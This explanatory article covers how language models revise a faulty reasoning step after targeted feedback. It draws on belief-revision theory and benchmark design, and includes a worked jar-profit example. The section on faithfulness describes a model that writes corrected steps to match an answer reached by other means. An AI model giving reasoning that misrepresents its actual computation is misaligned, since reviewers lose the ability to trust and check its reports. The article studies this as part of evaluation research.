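# How language models can revise only the faulty step of their reasoning after targeted feedback

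## What it means to revise only the faulty part

Localised revision means correcting one faulty step in a language model's written reasoning, along with any later steps and conclusions that depend on it, and leaving the rest unchanged. It is needed whenever a person or a program finds a mistake at a particular point in the reasoning and tells the model about it. Models often either keep conclusions that have lost their support or rewrite parts that had nothing wrong with them. Philosophers and computer scientists were working on much the same problem, for rational belief and for databases, decades before language models could reason in prose.

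### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The text before any given point is called the prefix. Each new token depends on the whole prefix, which includes the user's question, any instructions and everything the model has written since.

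Models that people use for mathematics or programming usually write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats a trace as a sequence of sentences and describes how recent reasoning models separate it from the final answer with a pair of markers. A sentence is a slightly awkward unit for correcting errors, since it can hold two calculations. A step, meaning a piece of the trace that states a single assumption, inference or calculation, is more useful.

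Every token a model writes stays in its input, so a mistake on line two is still there when the model writes line twenty. Early text can strongly affect what follows even when it carries little content. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took traces that three small reasoning models had written for school arithmetic problems, replaced the first token, kept the next 199 and let the models continue. In the smallest model, traces that had opened with "Okay" or "Alright" continued for another 1,461 tokens on average. When the opening was changed to "To", they continued for only 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Much of the effect depended on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it computes the next one. When the researchers blocked attention to the first token at a small number of sensitive positions, the difference in length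 between continuations after the two kinds of opening shrank by 51–96%.

Mistakes influence later attempts in the same way. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong draft solutions and asked each model to check the draft and then solve the problem afresh. On ten of the harder problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six percentage points on any of four competition sets. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, attempts made after a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than fresh attempts did. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect, though the warning covered the whole draft and did not identify a faulty step. Correct work also influences what a model writes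 later. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes how a model's earlier answers steer its later answers to different questions when nobody has asked it to be consistent.

This kind of influence differs from logical support. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures an earlier sentence's influence by having the model resample it into one with a different meaning, then comparing how likely a later sentence is with each version. A step may well score high for a later step that doesn't logically depend on it, and this is one way a model comes to rewrite sound work after a correction. The text can also have too little influence. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may not use the trace, in which case correcting a step changes nothing after it.

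### The jar example

Suppose a trader ships 12 boxes of 8 jars. Some jars break on the way, the rest sell at 5 each, and shipping costs 10 a box. A model works out the profit in six steps. A reviewer then tells it that step S2 is wrong because the model assumed that a quarter of the jars break, when one eighth do.

| Step | As first written | Rests on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 12 boxes of 8 jars make 96 | the problem | no change |
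| S2 | A quarter break, which is 24 | S1 and the breakage rate | One eighth break, which is 12 |
| S3 | The trader sells 72 | S1, S2 | The trader sells 84 |
| S4 | At 5 each they bring 360 | S3 | At 5 each they bring 420 |
| S5 | Shipping 12 boxes at 10 costs 120 | the problem | no change |
| S6 | The profit is 240 | S4, S5 | The profit is 300 |

The reviewer gives targeted feedback by naming a particular step and saying what is wrong with it. S2, S3, S4 and S6 are the must-change steps, and S1 and S5 are the must-keep steps. A tester can use these two lists to score any revision the model produces. The third column determines which list a step belongs to, regardless of the step's order in the trace. It amounts to a dependency graph, a record of which earlier steps each step depends on. A program that follows the graph from S2 reaches S3, S4 and S6, which it can then recompute. It never reaches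 S5, which stays as it is even though it comes after the fault.

A step that depends on the faulty one does not always need to change. Suppose there were a seventh step, "so the trader makes a profit". The model has to recheck it because it depends on S6, but it remains true when the figure changes from 240 to 300, so its wording should stay the same. The must-change steps are therefore the faulty step and any later steps whose content has to change as a result.

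Inertia means keeping a conclusion after its support is gone. A model shows inertia if it corrects S2 to 12 but still reports a profit of 240, or if it carries the correction through to 84 jars but leaves the takings at 360. Over-editing means changing more than the fault requires, for instance correcting the breakage but also charging for shipping by the jar. Over-editing can be hard to spot by checking only the final answer, because a model may discard all six steps, write a different calculation and still arrive at 300.

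*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) measured a version of both failures with short logic puzzles. The model answers a question, then answers it again after one premise is edited. Among puzzles the model first answered correctly, the inertia rate is the share of answers that should have changed but didn't, and the over-flip rate is the share that should have stayed the same but changed. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 67% of the original questions and 47% of the edited ones correctly, with an inertia rate of 60% and no over-flips. It was right every time the edit added support for the statement in question, and wrong every time the edit removed support or introduced a fact that defeated the old conclusion. Phi-4-mini did much better, with an inertia rate of 20%, but it over-flipped in 10% of cases. Each run had only 20 or 30 puzzles and the largest models had about 4 billion parameters, so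 the percentages are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026. The results do show that the two failures are separate, and that a model can avoid one but still make the other often.

Local corrections make a model's reasoning easier to oversee. A reviewer who has already checked S1 and S5 can go on relying on that work if the model leaves them alone. After a full rewrite, the reviewer must start again and may find new errors in steps that were previously correct. A local change also lets the reviewer see what the feedback did. *BeliefShift* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues for the argument that current methods of editing a model's beliefs are not consistent or local enough for trustworthy belief management. Hase and colleagues discuss a model's beliefs in general rather than the steps of one trace, but they also want changes to stay local.

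Programmers tend to prefer small patches for similar reasons. Much of the best-measured evidence on local repair comes from code, where the smallest correct fix is often known. The definitions above carry over fairly easily from code to prose, but the dependency graph is harder to transfer because a step in prose can depend on an earlier one without mentioning it, whereas a line of code names the variables it uses.

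### Wrong assumptions and illegal inferences

S2 assumes the wrong breakage rate. The arithmetic that follows is sound, so once the model has the right rate, it can repeat the same calculations and get the right profit.

An illegal inference is a step from premises to conclusion that the rules of the domain do not allow. For example, a model solving x² = 5x might divide both sides by x and report x = 5 as the only solution. The premise is correct, but dividing by x is legal only when x is not zero, and the equation does not rule out zero. The safe method is to move everything to one side, which gives x² − 5x = 0, and factor it into x(x − 5) = 0. This gives both x = 5 and x = 0, the solution lost in the division.

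It is less obvious here what should change. Substituting 5 into the equation gives 25 on both sides, so 5 is a solution even though the step that produced it was invalid. The claim that 5 is the *only* solution is false, because 0 is also a solution. Some later results change and others don't. If the trace adds the solutions, the total is 5 before and after the correction, but if it multiplies them, the product drops from 5 to 0. Feedback about an invalid inference removes one reason for a conclusion, and the model has to drop the conclusion only if no other reason supports it. A model that responds by discarding x = 5 has over-edited, and one that still reports a single solution shows inertia.

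### Recording the reasons for each belief

The computer scientist Jon Doyle built this rule into software in the 1970s. His truth maintenance system sits inside a larger reasoning program and stores the reasons for each belief. According to *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), these stored reasons let a program update its beliefs incrementally when it retracts a hypothesis and pinpoint the assumptions behind any belief.

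Doyle's later *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) represents each belief as a node and gives each reason three parts: a list of nodes that must be held, a list of nodes that must not be held, and the node that follows if both conditions are met. In the jar example, the reason for S3 has S1 and S2 in its first list and nothing in its second. The reason for S2 could use the second list, letting the program assume a breakage rate of a quarter *unless* it holds a better figure. When the reviewer's message supplies that figure, S2 loses its reason, S3 then loses its support, and so do S4 and S6, while the reasons for S1 and S5 are unaffected. The system may hold a node only if a non-circular chain of valid reasons supports it. A belief such as x = 5 therefore stays while it has at least one independent justification and goes when the last one fails.

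Such a system does not interpret its nodes. It can withdraw "24 jars break" and everything derived from it, but the reasoning program around it has to work out the values 12, 84, 420 and 300.

### The principle of minimal change

Philosophers reached the question by way of rational belief. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory known by their initials as AGM, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes as still the core of the field. AGM represents what an agent believes as a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Three operations change the set. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p together with enough else that p no longer follows. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the result consistent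 (so long as p is itself consistent), and the theory builds it out of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise its beliefs to include p, an agent first gives up whatever implies that p is false, then adds p. By the principle of minimal change, it should give up only as many beliefs as it must.

That principle alone does not determine which beliefs to abandon. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt a standard illustration. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. Then it turns out that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The beliefs now conflict, and dropping any one of the original three would restore consistency. AGM chooses by ranking beliefs according to how much they are worth keeping, but it offers little guidance on where the ranking should come from. Exact AGM revision is also intractable in the worst case. Targeted feedback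 removes much of the difficulty because the reviewer has already identified which step to give up.

A set closed under consequence represents a trace poorly because it records what the agent believes but not why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects the opposite, and both have revised correctly. Similarly, whether the 120 in S5 should change depends on how the model reached it. It must stay because it is the cost of shipping 12 boxes at 10 each. If the model had instead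 calculated it as the value of 24 broken jars at 5 each, it would have to fall to 60. Models of belief that use a "base" of independently held sentences handle such cases better, because a merely derived belief is removed when the beliefs supporting it are removed.

The closed-set theory also has a disputed postulate called Recovery, under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything that was lost with it. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the source confirmed only a child. Similarly, a model that has withdrawn "24 jars break" and then learns only that some jars broke has no grounds for restoring the 24.

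AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, so an agent that followed it would accept feedback even when it marked a correct step as faulty. Later theories let the agent reject the new sentence after weighing it against the beliefs it contradicts.

Doyle thinks philosophers have often overstated the contrast between AGM, which emphasizes coherence among beliefs, and truth maintenance, which emphasizes their foundations. His own truth maintenance system was designed to move to a new set of beliefs as close as possible to the old one, but it only approximated this because the exact computation was slow. When a trace is corrected, the recorded reasons determine which steps have lost their support, and minimal change means leaving the other steps as they are.

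### What minimal revision cannot learn

When evidence keeps arriving, minimal revision cannot learn some things that other revision methods can. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from this established result. In its framework, an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility. After each observation, minimal revision moves the most plausible worlds that fit the observation to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

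The proof needs only three worlds, which can be pictured as three diagnoses of a broken machine: only the fan has failed, only the pump has failed, or both have. The agent receives only true reports of failures. To settle on "fan only" when the fan alone has failed, it must rank that diagnosis above "both" from the start, because every report of a failed fan fits the two equally well. The same goes for "pump only". If both parts have failed, a report about the fan moves "fan only" to the top and a report about the pump moves "pump only" to the top, so "both" never gets there, however many reports arrive. A cruder method, which eliminates every diagnosis that a report contradicts, is left with "both" after one report about each part.

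Baccini and colleagues then show that minimal revision succeeds, given a suitable starting ranking, whenever each world has a finite set of observations that singles it out. It also succeeds whenever there are finitely many possibilities and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true. In the machine example, the difficulty disappears if the agent can also receive reports that a part still works and starts by ranking the three diagnoses as equally plausible.

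This objection does not apply to a single repair like the one to S2, where the reviewer has supplied the right figure and the model does not have to find it. Localised revision is also not the same as making the smallest possible edit, since all six steps might have had to change if the number of boxes had been wrong. The objection is stronger when corrections come one after another, because a model that changes as little as possible each time may never check whether it has misread the problem.

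Mistaken reports make matters worse, even when later reports correct them. In a version of the example with a fourth diagnosis, that both parts work, all four diagnoses start out equally plausible, and in fact only the fan has failed. The agent first gets two false reports, that the pump has failed and that the fan works. It then gets a true report that the fan has failed, followed by repeated true reports that the pump works. Minimal revision leaves the agent sure that the pump works but permanently undecided about the fan, despite the true report that it had failed. Eliminating contradicted diagnoses is worse, because the first false report permanently rules out the correct one. The method that recovers is a more radical reordering, which moves every diagnosis that fits the latest report ahead of every diagnosis that does not.

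## Building a test in which the right revision is known

To tell whether a model revised only the faulty part of a trace, a tester has to know the right revision in advance. This is hard with mistakes that models make on their own, because someone must find the fault, decide where it began and work out what it affected. Many researchers therefore start from reasoning they know is correct and insert a fault themselves.

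### Inserting one fault

In the correct version of the jar example, 12 jars break, the other 84 sell for 420 and the profit is 300. A tester can turn this into a test item by changing the breakage rate in S2 from one eighth to a quarter and recomputing the steps that depend on it. This gives the faulty trace, with 24 broken jars and a profit of 240. The later steps need to be recomputed because if they still gave 84, 420 and 300, a model could produce a perfect trace by correcting S2 alone, and the test would not show whether the model carries a correction forward.

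Steps whose content differs between the two traces go on the must-change list, and the rest go on the must-keep list. This comparison also works for illegal inferences. In the earlier example of x² = 5x, it puts the product of the solutions on the must-change list and their sum on the must-keep list.

The tester also has to make sure that each trace contains only one fault. If one of the must-keep steps is also faulty, a model that rightly fixes it will seem to have over-edited. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people find errors in model reasoning, describes inserting errors into traces for nine problems and checking by hand that each altered trace contained exactly one intended error.

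In formal logic, a program can work out which claims should change after an update and which should stay the same. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,440 problems about arguments that support or defeat one another. In one of its 12 tasks, the model receives a set of premises and rules, then an update, and must report which claims change status and what their new status is. A logic engine computes the status of every claim before and after the update, and the claims that differ form the correct answer. Each problem also includes claims that stay the same, to detect whether a model reports changes that did not happen. A second engine, written independently, gave the same result for every status the researchers compared.

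For code, a test suite can partly substitute for such an engine. Tests that failed because of a bug should pass after the repair, and tests that passed before should still pass. Ordinary prose has neither an engine nor tests, so the tester must write a reference version of each step by hand or use only problems that a program can solve.

The model then receives the problem, the faulty trace and the feedback, for instance "S2 is wrong: one eighth of the jars break, not a quarter", and writes a revised trace. If the problem states the breakage rate, a model could find the fault by rereading the problem; otherwise, it can get the right figure only from the feedback. The tester should therefore record whether the problem states the rate.

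### Scoring a revision

Two scores cover the steps, and final accuracy covers the answer:

correction score = must-change steps that are now correct ÷ all must-change steps

preservation score = must-keep steps that still mean the same ÷ all must-keep steps

final accuracy = items with the right final answer ÷ all items

The table applies them to three revisions of the jar trace.

| Revision | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | Must-change steps correct | Must-keep steps preserved | Final answer |
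|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only S2 | 96 | 12 | 72 | 360 | 120 | 240 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | wrong |
| Right throughout | 96 | 12 | 84 | 420 | 120 | 300 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | right |
| Rewrites everything | 96 | 12 | 84 | 420 | 150 | 270 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | wrong |

The top and bottom rows get the same mark for final accuracy, although they need opposite remedies. The model in the top row accepted the correction but did not carry it forward. The model in the bottom row carried it through to the takings, but then got wrong a shipping cost that nobody had criticised. It loses two marks for that one slip in S5, because S6 is also wrong. The subtraction in S6 is correct (420 minus 150 is 270), so its error comes entirely from S5. A tester who wants to separate new errors from inherited ones can also note the first step at which each revision departs from the reference.

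Merging the two step scores into one would be a mistake. In a 20-step trace with two must-change steps, a model that ignores the feedback still gets 18 steps right, or 90%. A score that measures only whether the model acted on the feedback would miss any damage to steps that were already correct. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of feedback, reports that many revisions address every point raised but still fail because they break a requirement that the previous attempt had met. Code repair researchers also measure how much text a patch changes and how much of that change was necessary.

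Steps have to be compared by meaning, since a revised trace rarely repeats the original wording. For example, "Twelve jars are lost" and "One eighth break, which is 12" are the same step. A program can compare numbers and equations, but for most prose a person or another model has to judge whether two steps make the same claim.

Steps are harder to match when the model takes a different route. It might reason that each box of 8 loses one jar, leaving 7, and that 12 boxes of 7 make 84. That is correct, but the trace no longer contains the total of 96 or the 12 broken jars. *CAP-CoT* (2026) describes a way to compare two chains of reasoning that would also suit scoring. A model breaks each chain into units with a premise, an operation and a conclusion, then matches units that play the same role in the solution. It records any unit without a partner as missing, redundant or an alternative. The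 84 would then match S3, and the tester would have to decide beforehand whether the missing 96 counts as a lost must-keep step. There is a good case for counting it, since a reviewer who had already checked the 96 now has new arithmetic to check.

### Why the test needs a run without feedback

A model might correct S2 because of the feedback, or because it had a second chance. To separate the two, the tester also gives the model the same problem and faulty trace and asks for a revision without saying what is wrong. The gain from the feedback is the model's score with feedback minus its score without it.

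The groups being compared should differ only in the feedback they receive. The plan for *DeFAb* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, gives both groups an initial proposal and one revision, with the same evidence, prompt style, output limit and rule for choosing the final answer. Only one group sees a checker's account of the proposal's consequences. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) includes a similar "second-chance" condition, in which models that have proposed a repair to faulty traffic data reconsider it using only the original evidence.

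Experiments with inserted errors show how much models can correct without feedback. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving mathematics problems and stopped them after 100 tokens. Another model then altered the unfinished solution, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued from the altered text as though it had written it, with no hint that anything was wrong. In one problem, the altered text set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives the multiplier as 1.2, and corrected the overtime pay from $15 an hour to $12.

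On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model Command R7B solved 88.0% without an inserted error and 10.8% with one. Llama 3.3 70B went from 96.4% to 43.1%, and DeepSeek's R1, a large model trained to reason at length, went from 96.4% to 89.3%. If R1 solved 95% of the altered problems after targeted feedback, that would be weak evidence that it had used the feedback, because it solved nearly as many without any. The same score from Command R7B would be almost entirely due to the feedback.

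These recovery rates do not transfer directly to the revision of a finished trace. In the experiment, the models had not yet built anything on the error, whereas the jar trace already contains three wrong results consistent with the wrong breakage rate. Errors inserted by another model may also be easier to spot than a model's own. The source of the surrounding text can matter too. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, recovered on 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when it had written the opening itself but on only 24.0% when a different model had. Testing every model on the same traces may therefore understate how well some of them can revise their own.

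Other models hardly recover at all. *Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) used a test called Modify One Step on LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, two models that reason about images. A separate language model chose an influential step in the first half of a trace and made it wrong, and the model being tested wrote the rest. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. Words such as "wait" or "however" often signal that a model is reconsidering. On 1,000 problems from the MathVista benchmark, LLaVA-CoT used such a word after the error in 104 cases and got 27.9% of those right, while VL-Rethinker did so in 94 cases and got 63.8% right. Counting these words is therefore a poor substitute for checking the steps.

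A model that reaches the right answer after an inserted error may have repaired the error, or it may have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. To tell these apart, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a version of the experiment that hides the question, so the model can't start over.

### Irrelevant feedback and false flags

A model may treat any comment as a reason to make changes. To check for this, the tester gives it the faulty jar trace with a remark that is similar in length and tone to the real feedback but has no bearing on the profit, such as a complaint that S5 does not mention the colour of the boxes. If the model corrects S2 as often after this remark as after the real feedback, the content of the feedback made no difference. If it changes S1 or S5, the test shows over-editing that any comment can trigger.

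Models differ widely in how often irrelevant information changes their answers. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) arranged made-up categories in a tree in which lower branches normally inherit the properties of higher ones. They then gave models facts about a branch unrelated to the question. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of these facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time.

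A false flag calls a correct step wrong. The tester takes the correct jar trace and tells the model that S5 should be 150. Nothing should change, so all six steps are must-keep steps and the correction score does not apply. The test needs this control because a model that obeys every comment would get full marks if every comment were right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler version, which returns a model's answer with a verdict of right or wrong regardless of whether the answer is correct. The no-feedback reference is a fresh answer to the same question.

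### Tests that change a premise

Most published benchmarks in this area change the information given to a model instead of criticising one of its steps, and they score its conclusions without checking its reasoning. They still measure whether the model drops a conclusion when it should and keeps it otherwise.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) provided an early example with Belief-R, a dataset that adapts an experiment from the psychology of reasoning. The model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one, so it should conclude that she will study late. The model then gets a third premise. If this is "if the library stays open then she will study late in the library", the expected answer changes to she may or may not, because the library could close. If the third premise is about having textbooks to read,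 the conclusion should stay the same, because the premise only adds another reason to study. Belief-R has 1,074 items in which the conclusion should change and 670 in which it should stay. Across about 30 models, those better at changing their conclusions tended to be worse at keeping conclusions that should stand.

The expected answers come from a majority vote of human annotators, and a strict logician could object to some of them. The first two premises still imply that she will study late, regardless of any added information about opening hours. A model that keeps its conclusion may therefore be reading the premises literally rather than failing to revise. This complicates a more recent result from Deveci and colleagues, who ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, on Belief-R and found that it almost never revised a conclusion when the expected answer required it. It scored 49.9, about what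 a model that never revised would get if the two kinds of item were averaged equally.

DeltaLogic, Dhanda's set of edited logic puzzles, avoids this problem by using edits with a definite logical effect. Suppose the question is whether a parcel is insured, and one premise is that every parcel from Leeds is insured. Inserting the fact that the parcel came from Leeds adds support, so the answer changes from uncertain to true. A second type of edit deletes that fact, which removes the support. A third inserts a fact that defeats the earlier conclusion, and a fourth adds an irrelevant fact, such as the parcel's colour, which should not change the answer.

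Write y₀ and y₁ for the correct answers before and after the edit, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ for the model's answers. Let C be the puzzles whose correct answer changes and U the puzzles whose correct answer stays the same. Then

inertia = P(ŷ₁ = ŷ₀ | puzzle in C, ŷ₀ = y₀)

over-flip = P(ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₀ | puzzle in U, ŷ₀ = y₀)

The condition ŷ₀ = y₀ excludes puzzles the model initially got wrong. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.650 before the edits to 0.450 after them, with an inertia rate of 0.600. Phi-4-mini's score fell from 0.950 to 0.850. When the edit removed support, Qwen3-4B never answered correctly afterwards, while Phi-4-mini did so two-thirds of the time.

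Dhanda also reports how often each model answered "Uncertain", which is useful because a model can score points by giving that answer every time. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did this on the edited puzzles and still scored 0.400, because "Uncertain" was correct whenever the edit had removed the support. A step-by-step test has a similar loophole if it credits a model for withdrawing a wrong figure without supplying the right one.

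The models were small and each run used only 20 or 30 puzzles, so these results are too limited to rank models. Qwen3-4B's drop from 0.650 to 0.450 means it got 9 answers right instead of 13, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 is about 43% to 82%. The test also compared only the probabilities that each model assigned to "True", "False" and "Uncertain". The models did not write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model would have changed the right steps.

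### Larger benchmarks

Several larger tests follow a model through more than one change. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add or remove facts and rules at each turn of a conversation. They report that models often fail to stay logically consistent. *AGM-Bench* turns the postulates of AGM theory into 2,400 artificial scenarios. The seven models tested nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they regularly changed more than necessary and disturbed unrelated beliefs. When revisions came one after another, models kept claims they should have withdrawn and withdrew claims that nothing had challenged. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated, a decline that a test with one correction per trace would miss.

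Sadhu and colleagues' main test set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions, and uses invented words so that models can't answer from memory. One part uses general rules that hold unless an exception turns up. After each new fact, testers ask the model whether a conclusion still holds and whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but revised its answer correctly in only 20.3% of cases. Asking a model only whether it accepts a correction could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

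Test settings can affect the scores as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate after supporting facts than after defeating ones, but the gap almost disappeared with its extended reasoning mode turned on. The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma-4-31B labelled 97.0% of the defeating facts correctly when asked first whether the conclusion held, but only 26.4% when asked for the label first. A tester who compares models, or compares feedback with no feedback, has to keep both settings fixed.

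*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to targeted feedback. In one of its two tasks, the model sees groups of three numbers, learns whether each group fits a hidden rule and lists the candidate rules that remain possible. In some conversations, a later message corrects an earlier piece of evidence. Suppose the candidates are that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10 and that they span at most 5. Learning that (4, 5, 6) fits leaves all three rules possible. Learning that (1, 2, 9) also fits eliminates the limit on the span. If the model is then told that (1, 2, 9) does not fit after all, it must restore that limit as a candidate and eliminate the other two rules, so deleting a line of its earlier reasoning is not enough.

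A program computes the correct list after every message, so the researchers can score updating and keeping separately. Qwen3.5-9B failed to update after a correction in 60.0% of the rule-finding conversations, and failed to keep a settled answer after redundant evidence in 47.0%. The researchers ran each conversation three times and counted a failure if any run went wrong, so these rates are higher than single-run rates would be. A model that failed each run independently 26% of the time would have a failure rate of about 60% by that rule. In a pilot on 135 rule-finding examples with irrelevant material mixed in, GPT-5.2 and two other leading models had error rates between 20% and 47%.

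Xu and colleagues also varied the gap between the bad evidence and its correction, and models without special training failed more often as the gap grew. A test built from reasoning traces should therefore place faults at different depths, since a model that handles a correction to its last step may still fail when the same fault lies 20 steps back.

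## Checking that the written steps produce the answer

A revision can score perfectly on correction and preservation even if the answer never depended on the changed steps, because both scores only compare texts. In the jar example, a model could use the reviewer's breakage rate to compute 300 internally, then write four corrected steps to match. The steps would be correct but poor evidence of how the model reached 300.

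Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A model may rely on a given line of its trace heavily or hardly at all. Code repair mostly avoids this problem because a computer runs a patch as written.

### Altering a step and running the model again

To find out whether a step matters, a tester can change it, delete everything after it and let the model continue to a new answer. Sampling makes answers vary even when nobody has touched the trace, so the tester does this many times, and runs the model equally often from the same point with the step intact. An answer "moves" if it differs from the one in the original trace. Then

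effect of the step = share of answers that move with the step altered − share that move with it intact

Suppose the tester changes S3 in the correct jar trace from 84 jars sold to 80 and deletes S4 to S6. A model that relies on S3 will get takings of 400 and a profit of 280. The table gives invented results for two models, with 100 continuations in each row.

| Invented example | Answer 300 | Answer 280 | Other answers | Share that moved |
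|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, S3 intact | 94 | 0 | 6 | 6% |
| Model A, S3 altered | 23 | 71 | 6 | 77% |
| Model B, S3 intact | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Model B, S3 altered | 91 | 3 | 6 | 9% |

For model A, the effect is 71 percentage points, and nearly all the changed answers are 280, the figure that the altered step implies. The match with 280 matters because an edit can also disrupt a model's reasoning and produce random wrong answers. For model B, the effect is 4 points, with a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, so S3 may have had no effect. If model B had corrected S3 after feedback, the new step would be weak evidence that the correction had changed its answer.

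Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues damaged models' written reasoning in several ways and found that larger models often still gave the same answers.

### Why an answer may stay the same

As with any inserted error, model B may have ignored S3 or repaired it, perhaps by going back to S1 and S2, which still give 96 jars and 12 breakages. The tester has to read the continuations to tell which it did.

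Models trained to reason often recover from errors in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open models in seven ways, at five points in each trace, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. On 600 mathematics problems that all the models could solve, most of the continuations usually still reached the right answer, even after they inserted a wrong step. Expressions of doubt became more frequent just after an edit. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy most consistently. A tester therefore needs another control, in which the step is reworded but still correct.

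When a model does not follow an error inserted into its reasoning, it is hard to tell whether it silently ignored the error or repaired it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had a judge model sort such continuations. The share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The count of answers that followed the error stayed the same, so it is the safer measure.

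Traces also repeat themselves, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes models recovering the right answer from other steps after an important one was edited. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) deal with this by testing each step twice. They slightly alter its numbers and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes. In a version of the paper that covers newer models, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of competition problems scored 0.005 or less, which means its confidence changed by at most half a percentage point on average. For the much larger Kimi-K2.6, the share was over 30%. The model has to answer immediately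 after the step, so the score can miss the importance of plans, which affect the answer only through later calculations.

### Which steps change the answer

*Thought Anchors* avoids that limitation by letting the model finish its reasoning. The researchers chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence the model continued 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, the researchers kept only continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

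importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows the more they differ. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work scored higher than those that recalled facts or calculated. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five symbols, until it proposed, in sentence 13, converting the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. The later calculations were necessary, but the model was likely to do them once it had adopted the plan.

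Few steps have an effect like that. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations from every step of traces by small Qwen models. With extended thinking off, only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps clearly changed the chance of reaching its final answer by more than ten percentage points. Those steps were also hard to identify by reading. Two self-checks in one trace looked much alike, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The best untrained judge model scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the data.

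The other 98% of steps may still affect the answer. If a model would write the same calculation every time, resampling it shows no effect, even though a wrong number there could make the answer wrong. Resampling is good for finding the steps that set a trace's direction, but altering a step is a more direct way to test a particular correction.

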